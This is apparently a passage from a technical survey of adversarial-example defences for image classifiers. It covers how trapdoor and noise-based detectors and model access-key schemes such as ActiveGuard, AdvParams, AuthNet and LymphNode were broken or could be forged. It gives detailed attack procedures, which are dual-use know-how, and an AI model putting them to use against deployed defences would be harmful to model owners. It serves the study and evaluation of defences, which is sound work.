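The published formula has $\|g_d\|\,\|g_x\|$ in the denominator instead of $\|g_d\|^2$, so it gives an orthogonal step only if the two gradients are equally long or already orthogonal. For example, suppose the classifier's gradient is $g_x=(3,1)$ and the detector's is $g_d=(2,0)$. The correct formula subtracts 1.5 times $g_d$ and leaves $(0,1)$, which doesn't affect the detector. The published one subtracts about 0.95 times $g_d$ and leaves $(1.10,1)$, which still makes the image easier to detect. The paper also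 says the step is orthogonal to the classifier's gradient, when it should say the detector's. Anyone who reuses the method needs the corrected version, but the error doesn't weaken the evidence that the defence fails, because the adversarial images work however they were found.

The alternating attack brought the AUC down to 0.02, meaning that in 98 out of 100 random pairs, the detector rated the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one. With the threshold set to reject 10 percent of clean images, the detector caught no attacks. A defender could also reject images that are too unlike the signature, but this would probably not help for long. The attacker could stop lowering the similarity once it reached a typical value for clean images, as Carlini and Wagner had done with the density detector.

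Carlini recorded the whole attack, which took two and a half hours from when he first opened the code. He found it rather discouraging that the attack was so ordinary, because a break that needs a new idea can reveal something general about adversarial examples, while one that needs only gradient descent on a sensible loss mostly shows that a particular defence doesn't work.

### Attacking without the signature

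Shan and colleagues also claimed robustness against an attacker who has the network but not the signature. Carlini's answer was to estimate it. The attacker runs an ordinary attack $\mathcal{A}$ on many images and averages the activations of the results:

$$\tilde\phi=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\mathcal{A}(x))\big].$$

The attacker then repeats the alternating attack with $\tilde\phi$ in place of $\phi$. If the trapdoor draws ordinary attacks towards it, their activations cluster around the signature, so their average is close to it. Otherwise the estimate is poor, but the detector also misses ordinary attacks. Keeping the signature secret therefore gives little protection from anyone who can run an attack on the network. Carlini says the defence fails under this threat model too, though he gives no separate AUC for it.

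He adds a more general argument. Suppose an attacker can find two adversarial versions of the same image, $x'$ and $x''$, whose activations are orthogonal, and submits one of them at random. Carlini says that the detector cannot then catch more than half of the attacks, by definition. This holds only if the detector's threshold is high enough. For any signature $\phi$,

$$\cos^2\big(h(x'),\phi\big)+\cos^2\big(h(x''),\phi\big)\le 1.$$

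When $\phi$ lies exactly halfway between the two sets of activations, both similarities are $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 could reject both images. If the threshold is 0.8, any image the detector rejects has a squared similarity above 0.64, so the other image has a similarity below 0.6 and gets through. The limit of 50 percent therefore applies when the threshold is at least 0.707. Clean images determine the threshold, so whether it is that high depends on how similar they are to the signature.

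The argument also depends on the detector storing only one signature per label. A detector that stored two could match one to each image. Carlini presents the pair of images as a thought experiment and doesn't report finding such a pair, so the attacks' measured success is much stronger evidence against the defence than this argument.

### The amended defence

Shan and colleagues accepted the result. In the published version of their paper, they describe two attacks they developed with Carlini and report that both effectively break the basic trapdoor. In the oracle signature attack, the attacker knows the signature. In the trapdoor vault attack, the attacker estimates it from ordinary adversarial examples, clustering these if a label has several trapdoors. Both attacks run for up to 10,000 steps, which Shan and colleagues consider a reasonable effort for an attacker.

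They responded with two changes. One is to compare only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can easily redraw at any time. Their earlier tests suggested that sampling reduces detection only slightly. On the traffic-sign model, about 900 neurons drawn at random from the later layers were enough to detect over 96 percent of ordinary attacks. The other change is to plant several trapdoors for each label, so that they cover more of the space of possible activations, with smaller gaps between them.

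These tests are reported only for MNIST, where the oracle signature attack got past the basic defence nearly 90 percent of the time. When the detector used a random 5 percent of the neurons, the attack's success rate fell to about 40 percent. Extra trapdoors made only a slight difference, because the attacker knew how many there were. The vault attack did a little worse because of errors in its estimate of the signature, and its success rate dropped below 40 percent when the defender combined random neuron sampling with extra trapdoors. These figures are rough, since each comes from ten attacks on each of five models.

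An attack success rate of 40 percent is still high for a security system, particularly if the attacker can try again. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this problem in a different randomised defence. It misclassified even unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit one image until the network got it wrong. If each attempt against the trapdoors had an independent 40 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92 percent of the time. The attempts may not be independent, since some images may pass under almost any sample of neurons and others under almost none. A system that locks users out after a rejection would also limit retries.

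The random sampling is also likely to be weak because a random subset of neurons gives a noisy estimate of the similarity over the full set. An attacker who pushes the full similarity well below the threshold should therefore pass under most subsets too. The attacker could also use EOT to average the detector's gradient over many subsets. An evaluation of the amended defence would need to include such an attack.

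Shan and colleagues call their results preliminary, say that lack of time limited their work on both the attacks and the remedies, and conclude that trapdoors have significant vulnerabilities. Carlini did not analyse the amended version and left open whether a stronger attack could evade it.

### Testing an image with noise

Detectors that rely on natural traces don't change how the defender trains the network. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed adding random noise to each incoming image and measuring how the logits change. People had already tried using noise to restore the correct label, which rarely works without a large loss of accuracy. Roth and colleagues looked for a subtler shift in the logits. They argued that an adversarial change is fitted to one exact image, so noise should partly undo it and push the logits back towards the true class. On a clean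 image, noise should not push the logits in any particular direction.

Suppose the network gives an image the label $y$. For every other class $i$, the test compares how far $y$ leads $i$ before and after adding noise $\eta$:

$$S_i(x)=\underbrace{Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i}_{\text{lead before noise}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_y-Z(x+\eta)_i\big]}_{\text{average lead after noise}}.$$

The defender estimates the average from many noisy copies of the image, then rescales the result for each pair of classes because some pairs are easier to confuse than others. The defender flags the image if the score for any class exceeds its threshold. The class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most is also a good guess at the true label, so the method can correct the label of an attacked image as well as reject the image.

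The test measures how the network's scores curve around an image, so it depends on the network being nonlinear. In the two-pixel linear model from the account of the C&W attack, noise with an average of zero doesn't change the average lead, so the test's score is zero for every image, attacked or not.

Roth and colleagues found some evidence about the shape of that surrounding region. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images from PGD were on average slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than clean images were (0.37 against 0.27 in $L_2$), so closeness to a boundary isn't enough to detect them. An adversarial image's distance to its original was only about 7.5 percent of its distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. As they added noise to the adversarial image, the network's confidence in the true class rose faster than its confidence in any other wrong class, but the true class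 never became the top prediction. They describe an adversarial image as lying in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class.

The reported detection rates were high, including against attacks they had not used to set up the method:

| Model | Attack | False positives (%) | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.8 | 95.0 |
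| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD, $L_2$ | 1.0 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | C&W, $L_2$ | 4.8 | 91.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | PGD averaged over noise | 4.5 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | PGD averaged over noise | 2.8 | 75.5 |

The last two rows show Roth and colleagues' own adaptive test, in which the attacker knew about the noise and, at every step, averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. They also tried differentiating through the statistical test itself, but found that averaging worked better. They compared the 71.4 percent with the dropout detector's 2 percent against an attack adapted to it.

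### Matching the logits of a clean image

Tramèr and colleagues found the gap in that adaptive test by considering the two leads in the formula separately. PGD keeps raising its loss for as long as it runs, so it produces an abnormally large lead before noise. C&W with $\kappa=0$ stops at the boundary, where the lead is small but noise easily reverses it. Averaging PGD over noise makes the lead survive the noise better, but it also leaves the network far too confident. Some invented numbers show how each attack gives itself away:

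| Image | Lead before noise | Average lead after noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| C&W, $\kappa=0$ | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 25 | 21 | 4 |

With a threshold of 1, the detector catches all three attacks. To get past it, an attacker needs an image for which the classifier's prediction is about as confident as for a clean image and about as stable under noise.

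Tramèr and colleagues got the first property by copying it. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from the target class and used PGD to minimise the distance between its logits and those of the attacked image:

$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time on CIFAR-10 within the original budget of 8/255, and the detector caught only 17 percent of the images. A slower version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise and needs thousands of passes through the network for each image, caught only 10 percent. Running ten tests raises more false alarms, so each test has to be more lenient. Averaging the matching loss over noisy copies then kept the logits close to the target's even after noise, and detection fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector flags clean images.

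Both adaptive attacks averaged over noise, but only the second had a suitable objective. Roth and colleagues averaged a loss that rewards confidence, which was one of the two things the detector could detect. *The Odds are Odd* assumed that all adversarial images share the peculiarities of those made by standard attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a common misconception. They also credit an independent group with a very similar attack, published in July 2019 as *Are Odds Really Odd?*

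### Combining noise with distance to a boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) had anticipated part of this problem in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. They accepted that an attacker can make an image stable under noise by pushing it deep into the target class, so they added a second test to catch images pushed too far.

Random noise rarely changes the label of a clean image, yet a gradient attack can change it in a few steps, because the directions that lead to a nearby boundary exist but are very rare. Yu and colleagues treat both properties as signs that an image is genuine. An adversarial image just past the boundary should be sensitive to random noise, while one far beyond it should be unusually hard to attack again.

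The detector makes three measurements. It adds Gaussian noise once and sums the changes in all the confidences. It runs PGD on the image and counts the steps needed to reach a randomly chosen label. It also counts the steps needed to reach any label other than the current one. If any of these numbers is too large, the detector rejects the image.

The detector worked very well against attackers who had the network but did not know a detector was in use. On ImageNet with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, it caught 97.6 percent of PGD images and 98.1 percent of those made with the C&W loss, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

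Yu and colleagues then built their own white-box attack, with a loss that had four terms. The first changes the label and the second keeps the confidences stable under noise. The other two try to make the image easy to attack again, by rewarding images that cross a boundary after a single further gradient step. With a budget of 0.1, large enough to leave visible distortion, they varied the size of the attack's steps. Against the PGD version of this attack on ImageNet, the tests caught these percentages, each at a false positive rate of 20 percent:

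| Step size | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen label | All tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.03 | 13.2 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 72.4 | 61.2 |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it got worse at passing the other test. Yu and colleagues concluded that an attacker cannot meet both criteria at once. The combined detector caught at least 49 percent of attacks in every setting they tried. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that compares an image with simplified copies of itself, caught almost none.

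Even on these figures, the detector would miss half the attacks and reject one clean image in five. In its worst result on CIFAR-10, it caught 37.4 percent of attacks at the same false positive rate, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the method on such data. CIFAR-10 networks tolerate much less noise, and the clean images lie relatively farther from the decision boundaries. Checking a clean image also took about five seconds, mostly because the detector has to run an attack on it.

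### A search along a straight line

The two criteria conflict for some attacks, but not for all images, because clean images of the target class normally meet both. An attack can succeed only if an image that meets both exists close enough to the one the attacker started with.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four-term loss had been too hard to optimise. They also found that the version of PGD in the code followed the raw gradient instead of taking its sign, which is unusual but which Yu and colleagues told them was deliberate. The cross-entropy gradient can be a hundred thousand times smaller when the network is confident than when it is undecided, so with that loss this version barely changes an image the network classifies confidently. At a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 percent with the C&W loss, a far larger gap than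 usual.

The omission also affected the defence, which used the same PGD code to count steps. The count was meant to indicate the distance to a boundary, but with raw gradients it also depends on how steep the loss is. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have been more effective with ordinary PGD, but left testing this as an exercise for readers.

Their attack avoids the four-term loss altogether. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get an adversarial image $x'$ in which the network is very confident. This image passes the noise test but lies too far from the boundary. The attack then looks for a suitable point on the straight line back to the original image:

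$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Every point on this line is within the budget, because the change is $\alpha$ times the one that PGD made. If a point is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, the search lowers $\alpha$. If it is close to the boundary but unstable, the search raises $\alpha$. (The paper prints these two adjustments the wrong way round.) For example, the search might find that 0.5 is too far from the boundary and 0.25 is too unstable, then succeed at 0.375. If a point fails both tests, the attack starts again with a new $x'$.

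An earlier version of the attack tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$. It took several minutes per image, because the detector runs its own attack on every candidate, and it sometimes missed a solution because the right value was below 0.0001. Binary search solved both problems. The attack then reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero and the ImageNet classifier's to less than 1 percent. It stayed within the threat model that Yu and colleagues had set, and the detector caught none of the adversarial examples on either dataset.

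The trade-off in the table above therefore came from the attack used. Each step size had given a different compromise between the two tests, and the detector had still caught about half of the images or more at every step size. For nearly all the originals, the search along the line found images that passed every test.

### Detectors on robust networks

These attacks all relied on ordinary networks, where a small change to the image can greatly change the activations and logits. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is difficult to match the logits of an image from another class on adversarially trained models, so their attack on the noise test would probably not work against a robust classifier. They leave open how well the test would then detect attacks, and whether an attack using a different loss could evade it.

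The defence described earlier with one detector for each class comes close to this combination, because its designers trained the detectors against adversarial examples. In one version, the highest-scoring detector chooses the label. In another, an ordinary classifier chooses the label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image.

The designers tested this second version with an attack that first fooled the classifier and then raised the detector scores of all the wrong classes. Only the predicted class's detector mattered, so this wasted much of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues again attacked one target class at a time, and robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Unlike the trapdoors and the two noise-based tests, neither version failed completely, but even the better one, with 37 percent robust accuracy, was less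 robust than PGD adversarial training with no detector.

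## Adversarial examples as access keys

An access-key scheme admits only people who can supply one of the owner's adversarial examples, whereas a detector rejects inputs that resemble attacks. To get past an access-key scheme, an attacker has to reproduce a pattern instead of avoiding it, and can use gradient descent for either task.

### Chen and Wu's locked model

Chen and Wu proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Protect your deep neural networks from piracy* (2018). They changed the loss function and trained a network from scratch so that it classifies an image correctly only if the image carries an authorised adversarial perturbation. Authorised users get a conversion module that adds the perturbation, and must run every image through it. Someone who steals the network but not the module can only give the network ordinary images.

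Xue and colleagues, who compared the scheme with their own ActiveGuard, report these accuracies for it:

| Dataset | Ordinary network (%) | Locked network, with perturbation (%) | Locked network, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.12 | 99.23 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.74 | 90.61 | 0.78 |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right about 10 percent of the time. The accuracies in the last column are far lower, so the network must still recognise digits to avoid the correct answer so reliably. That knowledge is still in the stolen weights, and a thief with some labelled images might recover part of it, for instance by checking whether images of a given digit usually get the same wrong label.

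Xue and colleagues have more practical objections. The owner has to train a special network, every image needs extra processing, and the scheme can't tell one authorised user from another.

### How ActiveGuard makes and checks a key

ActiveGuard asks for an adversarial image only once, when a user logs in, and the user sends ordinary images after that. It relies on the fact that a well-trained network is rarely unsure. Nearly all clean images get a high top confidence, and so do most adversarial examples. Xue and colleagues therefore put their keys in the nearly empty range between 0.10 and 0.50. (With ten classes, the top confidence can't be below 0.10.)

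Each key is an image that the network assigns to a chosen class $t$ with a chosen confidence $c$ of 0.20, 0.30 or 0.40. To make one, the owner runs the C&W attack with an extra term in its loss:

$$g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;0\Big)+\big|F(x')_t-c\big|.$$

The first part gets the image into class $t$, and the second pulls the confidence towards $c$. If the other nine classes have equal logits, a confidence of 0.30 means that the target's logit is only 1.35 higher than each of theirs.

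The published formula has the logit $Z(x')_t$ in the second part, where the method needs the confidence $F(x')_t$. A logit of 0.30 can correspond to almost any confidence, depending on the other logits. The confidence is 0.13 if the other nine logits are 0, and 0.96 if they are all −5. The keys worked in the experiments, so the code presumably used the confidence.

A control layer at the end of the network finds the top confidence, measures how far it is from each legal value, and admits the user if the nearest is less than 0.01 away. Everyone else gets a random label. For an admitted user, the system reloads the model without the control layer. All ten classes are legal, so the owner can tell from the label which user has logged in, but the label does not affect who is admitted.

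Ten classes and three confidence values give 30 users. Xue and colleagues made 100 keys for each user and measured how often the model accepted them. On MNIST, the acceptance rate ranged from 96 to 100 percent across users, averaging about 99. On CIFAR-10, it was 99 or 100 percent for every user.

With a key, accuracy was 99.15 percent on MNIST and 91.46 percent on CIFAR-10. Without one, it was 8.92 percent and 10 percent. The low figures don't measure how hard the defence is to break, because choosing among ten labels at random gives about 10 percent accuracy whatever the network has learned.

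A key shows only that someone is a user, so the owner needs separate proof of ownership. Xue and colleagues write a 13-digit number into the weights of one layer for this purpose. The number survived 50 passes of fine-tuning, but in the smaller network, pruning half the weights (setting them to zero) destroyed it, because low digits correspond to small weights and pruning removes those first. A number without the digits 0, 1 and 2 survived the pruning of 90 percent of the weights.

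### What the forgery test left out

To test for forgery, Xue and colleagues offered the model three kinds of image as fake keys, 10,000 of each for each dataset:

| Fake keys | Accepted on MNIST (%) | Accepted on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| FGSM examples | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Standard C&W examples | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Between one and ten images in 10,000 got through, but none of these methods is designed to produce a particular low confidence. Xue and colleagues explain the result by saying that their adversary "doesn't know the protection mechanism and parameter settings at all". The test therefore covers only a zero-knowledge attacker.

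The C&W row shows how little the test proves. With a margin $\kappa$ of zero, the search ends with equal confidence in the top two classes. These confidences can't add up to more than 1, so each is close to 0.50, or lower if the other classes have a noticeable share. Confidence this low is unusual, and it already puts the image near the range that ActiveGuard reserves for keys. The image fails because nothing in the search steers its confidence to 0.40.

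A forger with white-box access can steer an image as the owner does by running the owner's procedure. He needs the weights, an ordinary starting image and a legal value of $c$, which he can read from the control layer. If the legal values were hidden, he could make 41 images, one for each hundredth from 0.10 to 0.50, and some would land close enough to a legal value. His computation is the same as the owner's, so the acceptance rate of 96 to 100 percent is also the best available estimate of his success. Xue and colleagues did not run this attack, so this is an inference from their method.

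Someone without the weights can still do much better than 0.1 percent if he knows that keys have low confidence. Suppose he makes images that leave a substitute model unsure, and that their top confidences on the real model are spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.50. Each of the three legal values admits a window 0.02 wide, so the chance that one image passes is

$$\frac{3\times0.02}{0.40}=15\%.$$

After ten independent tries, the forger would have an 80 percent chance of getting in. The even spread is an assumption, and real images may well cluster near the top of the range, but the calculation shows how much of the reported protection depended on the forger's ignorance.

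The problem also gets worse as the scheme adds users. Xue and colleagues calculate that ActiveGuard can support 200 users if the confidence range is divided into 20 windows for each of ten classes. Each extra confidence value adds ten users and raises the blind forger's chance of success by five percentage points. At 200 users the windows fill the whole range, and practically any image with a top confidence below 0.50 is a valid key. C&W examples that stop at a class boundary would then be on the edge of the legal range without any steering.

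The owner could narrow the windows to a tolerance of 0.001, which would cut the 15 percent to 1.5 percent but reject more genuine keys. This would barely hinder a white-box forger, who can keep adjusting the image until the confidence is right and check the result before submitting it.

### Copying a key or removing the lock

An attacker may not need to compute a forged key. An ActiveGuard key is a fixed image that the model accepts every time, so anyone who copies the file or intercepts it on its way to the server can replay it. A login based on digital signatures can prevent this by requiring a response to a new challenge each time, but ActiveGuard's server sends no such challenge.

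An authorised user can also lend the key to someone else. The owner would see the borrower's activity under the lender's identity and could in principle cancel the lender's combination of class and confidence. This would require changing the control layer, which as described ignores the class.

The identification is also weak because a key's class and confidence determine whose key it is, so a forger who can choose both can choose whom to impersonate. Once the control layer is gone, an authorised user who can see the model's confidences can query the model repeatedly to search for an image with somebody else's class and confidence.

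For a thief who has copied the model, deleting the control layer is even simpler. Xue and colleagues count it as an advantage that their access control needs no retraining and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. But this also means that the network is complete without the layer and works for anyone who removes it. The access control can only work while the model stays on a server that the attacker can't modify, and there the owner could check a conventional credential before running the model.

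Some later schemes tie the key to each image to make copying harder. The survey *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one by Wu and colleagues, in which a separate network generates a different trigger for every image. An attacker who subtracts a clean image from its authorised version gets a trigger that works only on that image. The secret is then the generating network, which every authorised user has to hold.

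### Putting the key in the weights

An obvious alternative to a removable layer is to damage the network itself and give authorised users the means to repair it. *AdvParams* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) does this by applying an adversarial perturbation to the weights instead of the image. The method uses 300 labelled images to compute how the error depends on each weight in a chosen layer, then shifts the weight that affects the error most in the direction that raises it. It repeats these steps until the error passes a threshold. Each altered weight stays within the layer's normal range, so it doesn't stand out.

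Changing very few weights is enough to sharply reduce a network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, altering 47 of about 850,000 weights reduced accuracy from 92.02 to 10.86 percent. For a traffic-sign network with 23 million weights, 48 changes reduced it from 94.85 to 6.94 percent. The key lists the positions of the altered weights and the amount added to each. An authorised user subtracts those amounts to restore the network.

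Unlike the ActiveGuard test, the evaluation included an attacker who knew the method and had all the weights. He repeated the owner's search on the damaged network to find the weights that had probably changed, worked out the likely size of each change and reversed it:

| Dataset | Original accuracy (%) | After damage (%) | After the adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.01 | 10.36 | 56.28 |
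| CIFAR-10 | 92.02 | 10.86 | 62.03 |
| Traffic signs | 94.85 | 6.94 | 63.92 |

The attack recovered between 57 and 65 percent of the accuracy that the damage had removed, but Xue and colleagues call the defence robust because accuracy "still remains in a low level". Their introduction says accuracy was as low as 17.64 percent after the three attacks they tried, but that figure comes from pruning, by far the least effective of the three.

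Fine-tuning on a tenth of the test images recovered 44 to 62 percent accuracy. A thief could presumably run both attacks in turn, which Xue and colleagues did not test. They also do not report how well a new network trained on the same images would do, so it is hard to tell how much the stolen weights helped.

AdvParams also stops protecting the network once a user applies the key, because that user then has an ordinary working network and can pass it on without the key.

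### A perturbation on every image

Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AUTHNET*, return to the idea that every image must carry the key, and try to build the check into the network so that there is no separate part to delete. Their key consists of a mask and an offset, which the user applies to each pixel:

$$x'=\text{mask}\times x+\text{offset}.$$

The owner starts with a trained network, picks a layer near the middle, and selects a few of its channels that are usually almost inactive, such as 10 out of 256. Gradient descent then finds a mask and offset that make those channels active and leave the others roughly unchanged. Finally, the owner retrains the later layers on images with the key, which keep their correct labels, and images without it, which get random labels.

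The locked networks lost at most about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy for authorised users. Accuracy for unauthorised users ranged from 14 to 35 percent across the networks, which is higher than random guessing on most of the datasets but too low to be of much use.

Cai and colleagues tried two ways of forging the key. In the first, the attacker has up to 500 pairs of images with and without the key, averages the differences, and adds the result to new images. This gave 38 to 49 percent accuracy, and more pairs didn't help. When the owner also applied image-dependent noise to authorised images, the attack's accuracy fell to between 29 and 43 percent.

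More pairs didn't help because the attack assumes the wrong kind of key. Averaging would work if the key were only an offset, but the mask also multiplies each pixel. Suppose that at one pixel the mask is 0.4 and the offset 0.15. A brightness of 0.2 becomes 0.23, and a brightness of 0.7 becomes 0.43. The average difference is −0.12, which would turn 0.7 into 0.58 instead of 0.43. Yet the same two pairs determine the key exactly:

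$$\text{mask}=\frac{0.43-0.23}{0.7-0.2}=0.4,\qquad \text{offset}=0.23-0.4\times0.2=0.15.$$

Without the extra noise, an attacker could recover the key to within small rounding errors by fitting a straight line at each pixel to a handful of pairs. The noise would make the fit less exact, and only an experiment could show how much. Cai and colleagues report no attack of this kind.

Their second attack is properly adaptive. The attacker has the locked network and some labelled images, keeps the weights fixed, and uses gradient descent to find a new mask and offset that make the network classify those images correctly. With 10 percent of the training data, this forged key raised one network's accuracy from 23 to 70.93 percent, 17 points below the original network's. With 5 percent, another network reached 71.13 percent, 21 points below its original accuracy. Cai and colleagues say an attacker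 would need at least half the training data to get within 10 points.

Their results for the largest network look worse for the defence. A thief needs only a key that works nearly as well as the owner's, and one forged with just 2 percent of the training data reached 66.54 percent accuracy, compared with 74.54 percent for the genuine key.

This also limits the value of Cai and colleagues' theoretical argument. They generated 20 random keys, found that none worked well, and concluded that a search would have great difficulty finding the real one. But the failure of random keys is weak evidence that a search following the gradient would fail, and their own second attack is such a search.

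A thief may want the network for a different task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a locked CIFAR-10 network on traffic signs, and it classified them with 96.47 percent accuracy. They present the experiment as a success because the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without the key stayed low, but a thief who wanted a starting point for a traffic-sign classifier would have succeeded.

### A trigger from the user's hardware

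*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a backdoor trigger derived from the authorised device as the key. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond differently to the same signal, and the response determines the pattern that the system stamps on every image. The owner trains the network on stamped images with correct labels and unstamped ones with random wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a protected network was 94.13 percent accurate with the trigger and 6.02 percent without it.

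The network receives only an image with a pattern on it, so anyone who can produce a suitable pattern does not need the chip, even if the chip is very hard to copy.

Yang and colleagues tested this themselves. Their attacker has the full network and knows that a trigger exists, but not what it looks like or where it goes. He uses gradient descent to find a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that restore the correct labels:

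$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[J\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,\,y\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1\Big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term keeps the mask small. The attack got past their first design, and they say so plainly.

The second design adds randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. This guarantees that no change below a certain $L_2$ size can alter the vote. Against this version, the forged trigger gave 9.25 percent accuracy, compared with 9.47 percent for images with no trigger, so the attack did not raise accuracy.

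That is good evidence that the defence resists this particular attack, but the guarantee doesn't cover forgery in general. The genuine trigger has to change the network's answer from wrong to right, so on any image where it succeeds, it must be larger than the size the guarantee covers. A forged trigger can be just as large. The penalty on the mask in the formula above pushes the attack towards small triggers, which smoothing handles best, but an attacker can drop the penalty.

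### LymphNode's 32-bit key

Gradient descent worked against these keys because a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct result. Pei, Liu and Liu (2026), in *LymphNode*, check a string of bits instead. They choose 32 values from the output of the network's first layer and read the sixth binary digit after the point in each:

$$b=\big\lfloor |y|\cdot 2^6\big\rfloor \bmod 2.$$

A value of 0.40 gives 25.6, which rounds down to 25 and yields a 1. A value of 0.41 gives 26.24 and yields a 0. An authorised user makes changes too small to see to the image until all 32 digits match the secret key, which takes about two milliseconds per image. If the digits don't match, the network adds a disruptive pattern to its internal features, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 94.5 to 13.6 percent in a typical setting.

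A random image has a $2^{-32}$ chance of passing, or about one in four billion. This is far lower than ActiveGuard's 15 percent, but both figures apply only to forgers who guess.

Pei and colleagues report a forgery rate of zero against an attacker with 500 intercepted pairs of images, each pair showing an image before and after the user added the key. The attacker tries averaging the differences within the pairs and adding the result to a new image. He also tries training a neural network to turn ordinary images into authorised ones by minimising the error in each pixel.

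Neither method is designed to match the 32 digits that LymphNode checks. The first averages the changes made to the images, but these differ from image to image, so the average means very little. The second optimises for images that look right, but an image can be almost perfect in every pixel and still have about half its digits wrong. Pei and colleagues attribute the result to a "mathematical barrier", but they didn't test an attack that tries to match the digits, even though under their threat model the attacker can know how the defence works in general.

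The same 500 pairs would support a much simpler attack that needs neither the key nor the weights. Each value in the first layer depends only on a small square of pixels, so the attacker can compare the two images in each pair to see which squares the user changed. About half the digits need changing in any one image, so a few dozen pairs should reveal all the relevant squares. He can then copy those squares, with a small margin, from one authorised image into the same places in any other image. The first layer will compute the same values there, so the digits will match and the network will unlock.

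This attack is inferred from the published design, and Pei and colleagues didn't test it. The copied squares would damage the picture somewhat, and an owner could prevent the attack by moving the 32 positions from one image to the next. As described, though, the scheme is open to a form of replay, because an attacker who intercepts one image can use it to unlock the model for many others.

An attacker with the first layer's weights could recover the key by computing the digits for a few dozen authorised images and looking for positions where the digit is always the same. Pei and colleagues exclude this attacker from their main threat model, which denies the attacker access to internal features. But their fine-tuning test gives the attacker all the parameters, so the zero forgery rate and the fine-tuning result (52.46 percent accuracy after 50 passes) apply to different attackers. They acknowledge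 that someone who can modify the model could find and bypass the check.

### How the forgery tests compare

| Scheme | The key | Most demanding forgery test | Did the attack target the check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveGuard | One image with a set top confidence | Clean, FGSM and standard C&W images | No | At most 0.10% accepted |
| AdvParams | Positions and sizes of 23 to 48 changes to the weights | Repeating the owner's search | Yes | 56 to 64% accuracy |
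| AuthNet | A mask and offset for every image | Gradient search for a new key | Yes | About 71% accuracy with 5 to 10% of the training data |
| Authority Backdoor | A pattern derived from hardware | Gradient search for a new pattern | Yes | Broke the first design; 9.25% accuracy on the second |
| LymphNode | 32 bits in first-layer values | Averaging and image translation from 500 pairs | No | 0% accepted |

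The two schemes with almost no successful forgeries are also the only two whose designers didn't aim an attack at the check. Authority Backdoor's second design is the only one in the table that withstood an attack aimed at it, and it was tested against only one such attack.

The 2023 survey, which shares its lead author with ActiveGuard and AdvParams, lists resistance to forgery and to adaptive attacks among the properties an access-control scheme should have. Xue and colleagues write there that possible attacks on access control are "still blank", and argue that keys in two other schemes are hard to forge because the attacker doesn't know their format or can't extract them. ActiveGuard's forgery test was not adaptive. A fair test would give the attacker the modified C&W loss and count how many of the attacker's images the control layer admits.

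## Secret keys held by the server

An owner has to hand out access keys, because users must present them. Some defences avoid this by keeping the secret on the server, which applies it to every image that arrives. Users send ordinary images and hold nothing that an attacker could copy. But the server's answers depend on the secret, so an attacker can try to work it out from them. An attacker may also be able to cause a wrong label without learning the secret.

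### A backdoor on every image

In *AI-Guardian*, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) protect a network with a backdoor that the server triggers on every image. They had noticed that when an image carries both an adversarial change and a backdoor trigger, the network's answer usually follows the trigger, so always adding the trigger should make the adversarial change ineffective.

An ordinary backdoor gives every triggered image the same label, which would make the classifier useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore train one that gives each class a different new label. The server holds a mask $M$, a pattern $Z$ and a permutation $P$ of the labels. Where the mask is 1 the image's own pixel stays, and where it is 0 the pattern replaces it:

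$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z.$$

The defender trains the network $f$ so that $f(x)=y$ on ordinary images and $f(t(x))=P(y)$ on triggered ones. When an image arrives, the server adds the trigger, runs the network and reverses the permutation:

$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

If $P$ maps 3 to 7, the network labels a triggered 3 as a 7, and the server converts that label back to 3. The defender also adds a round of adversarial training.

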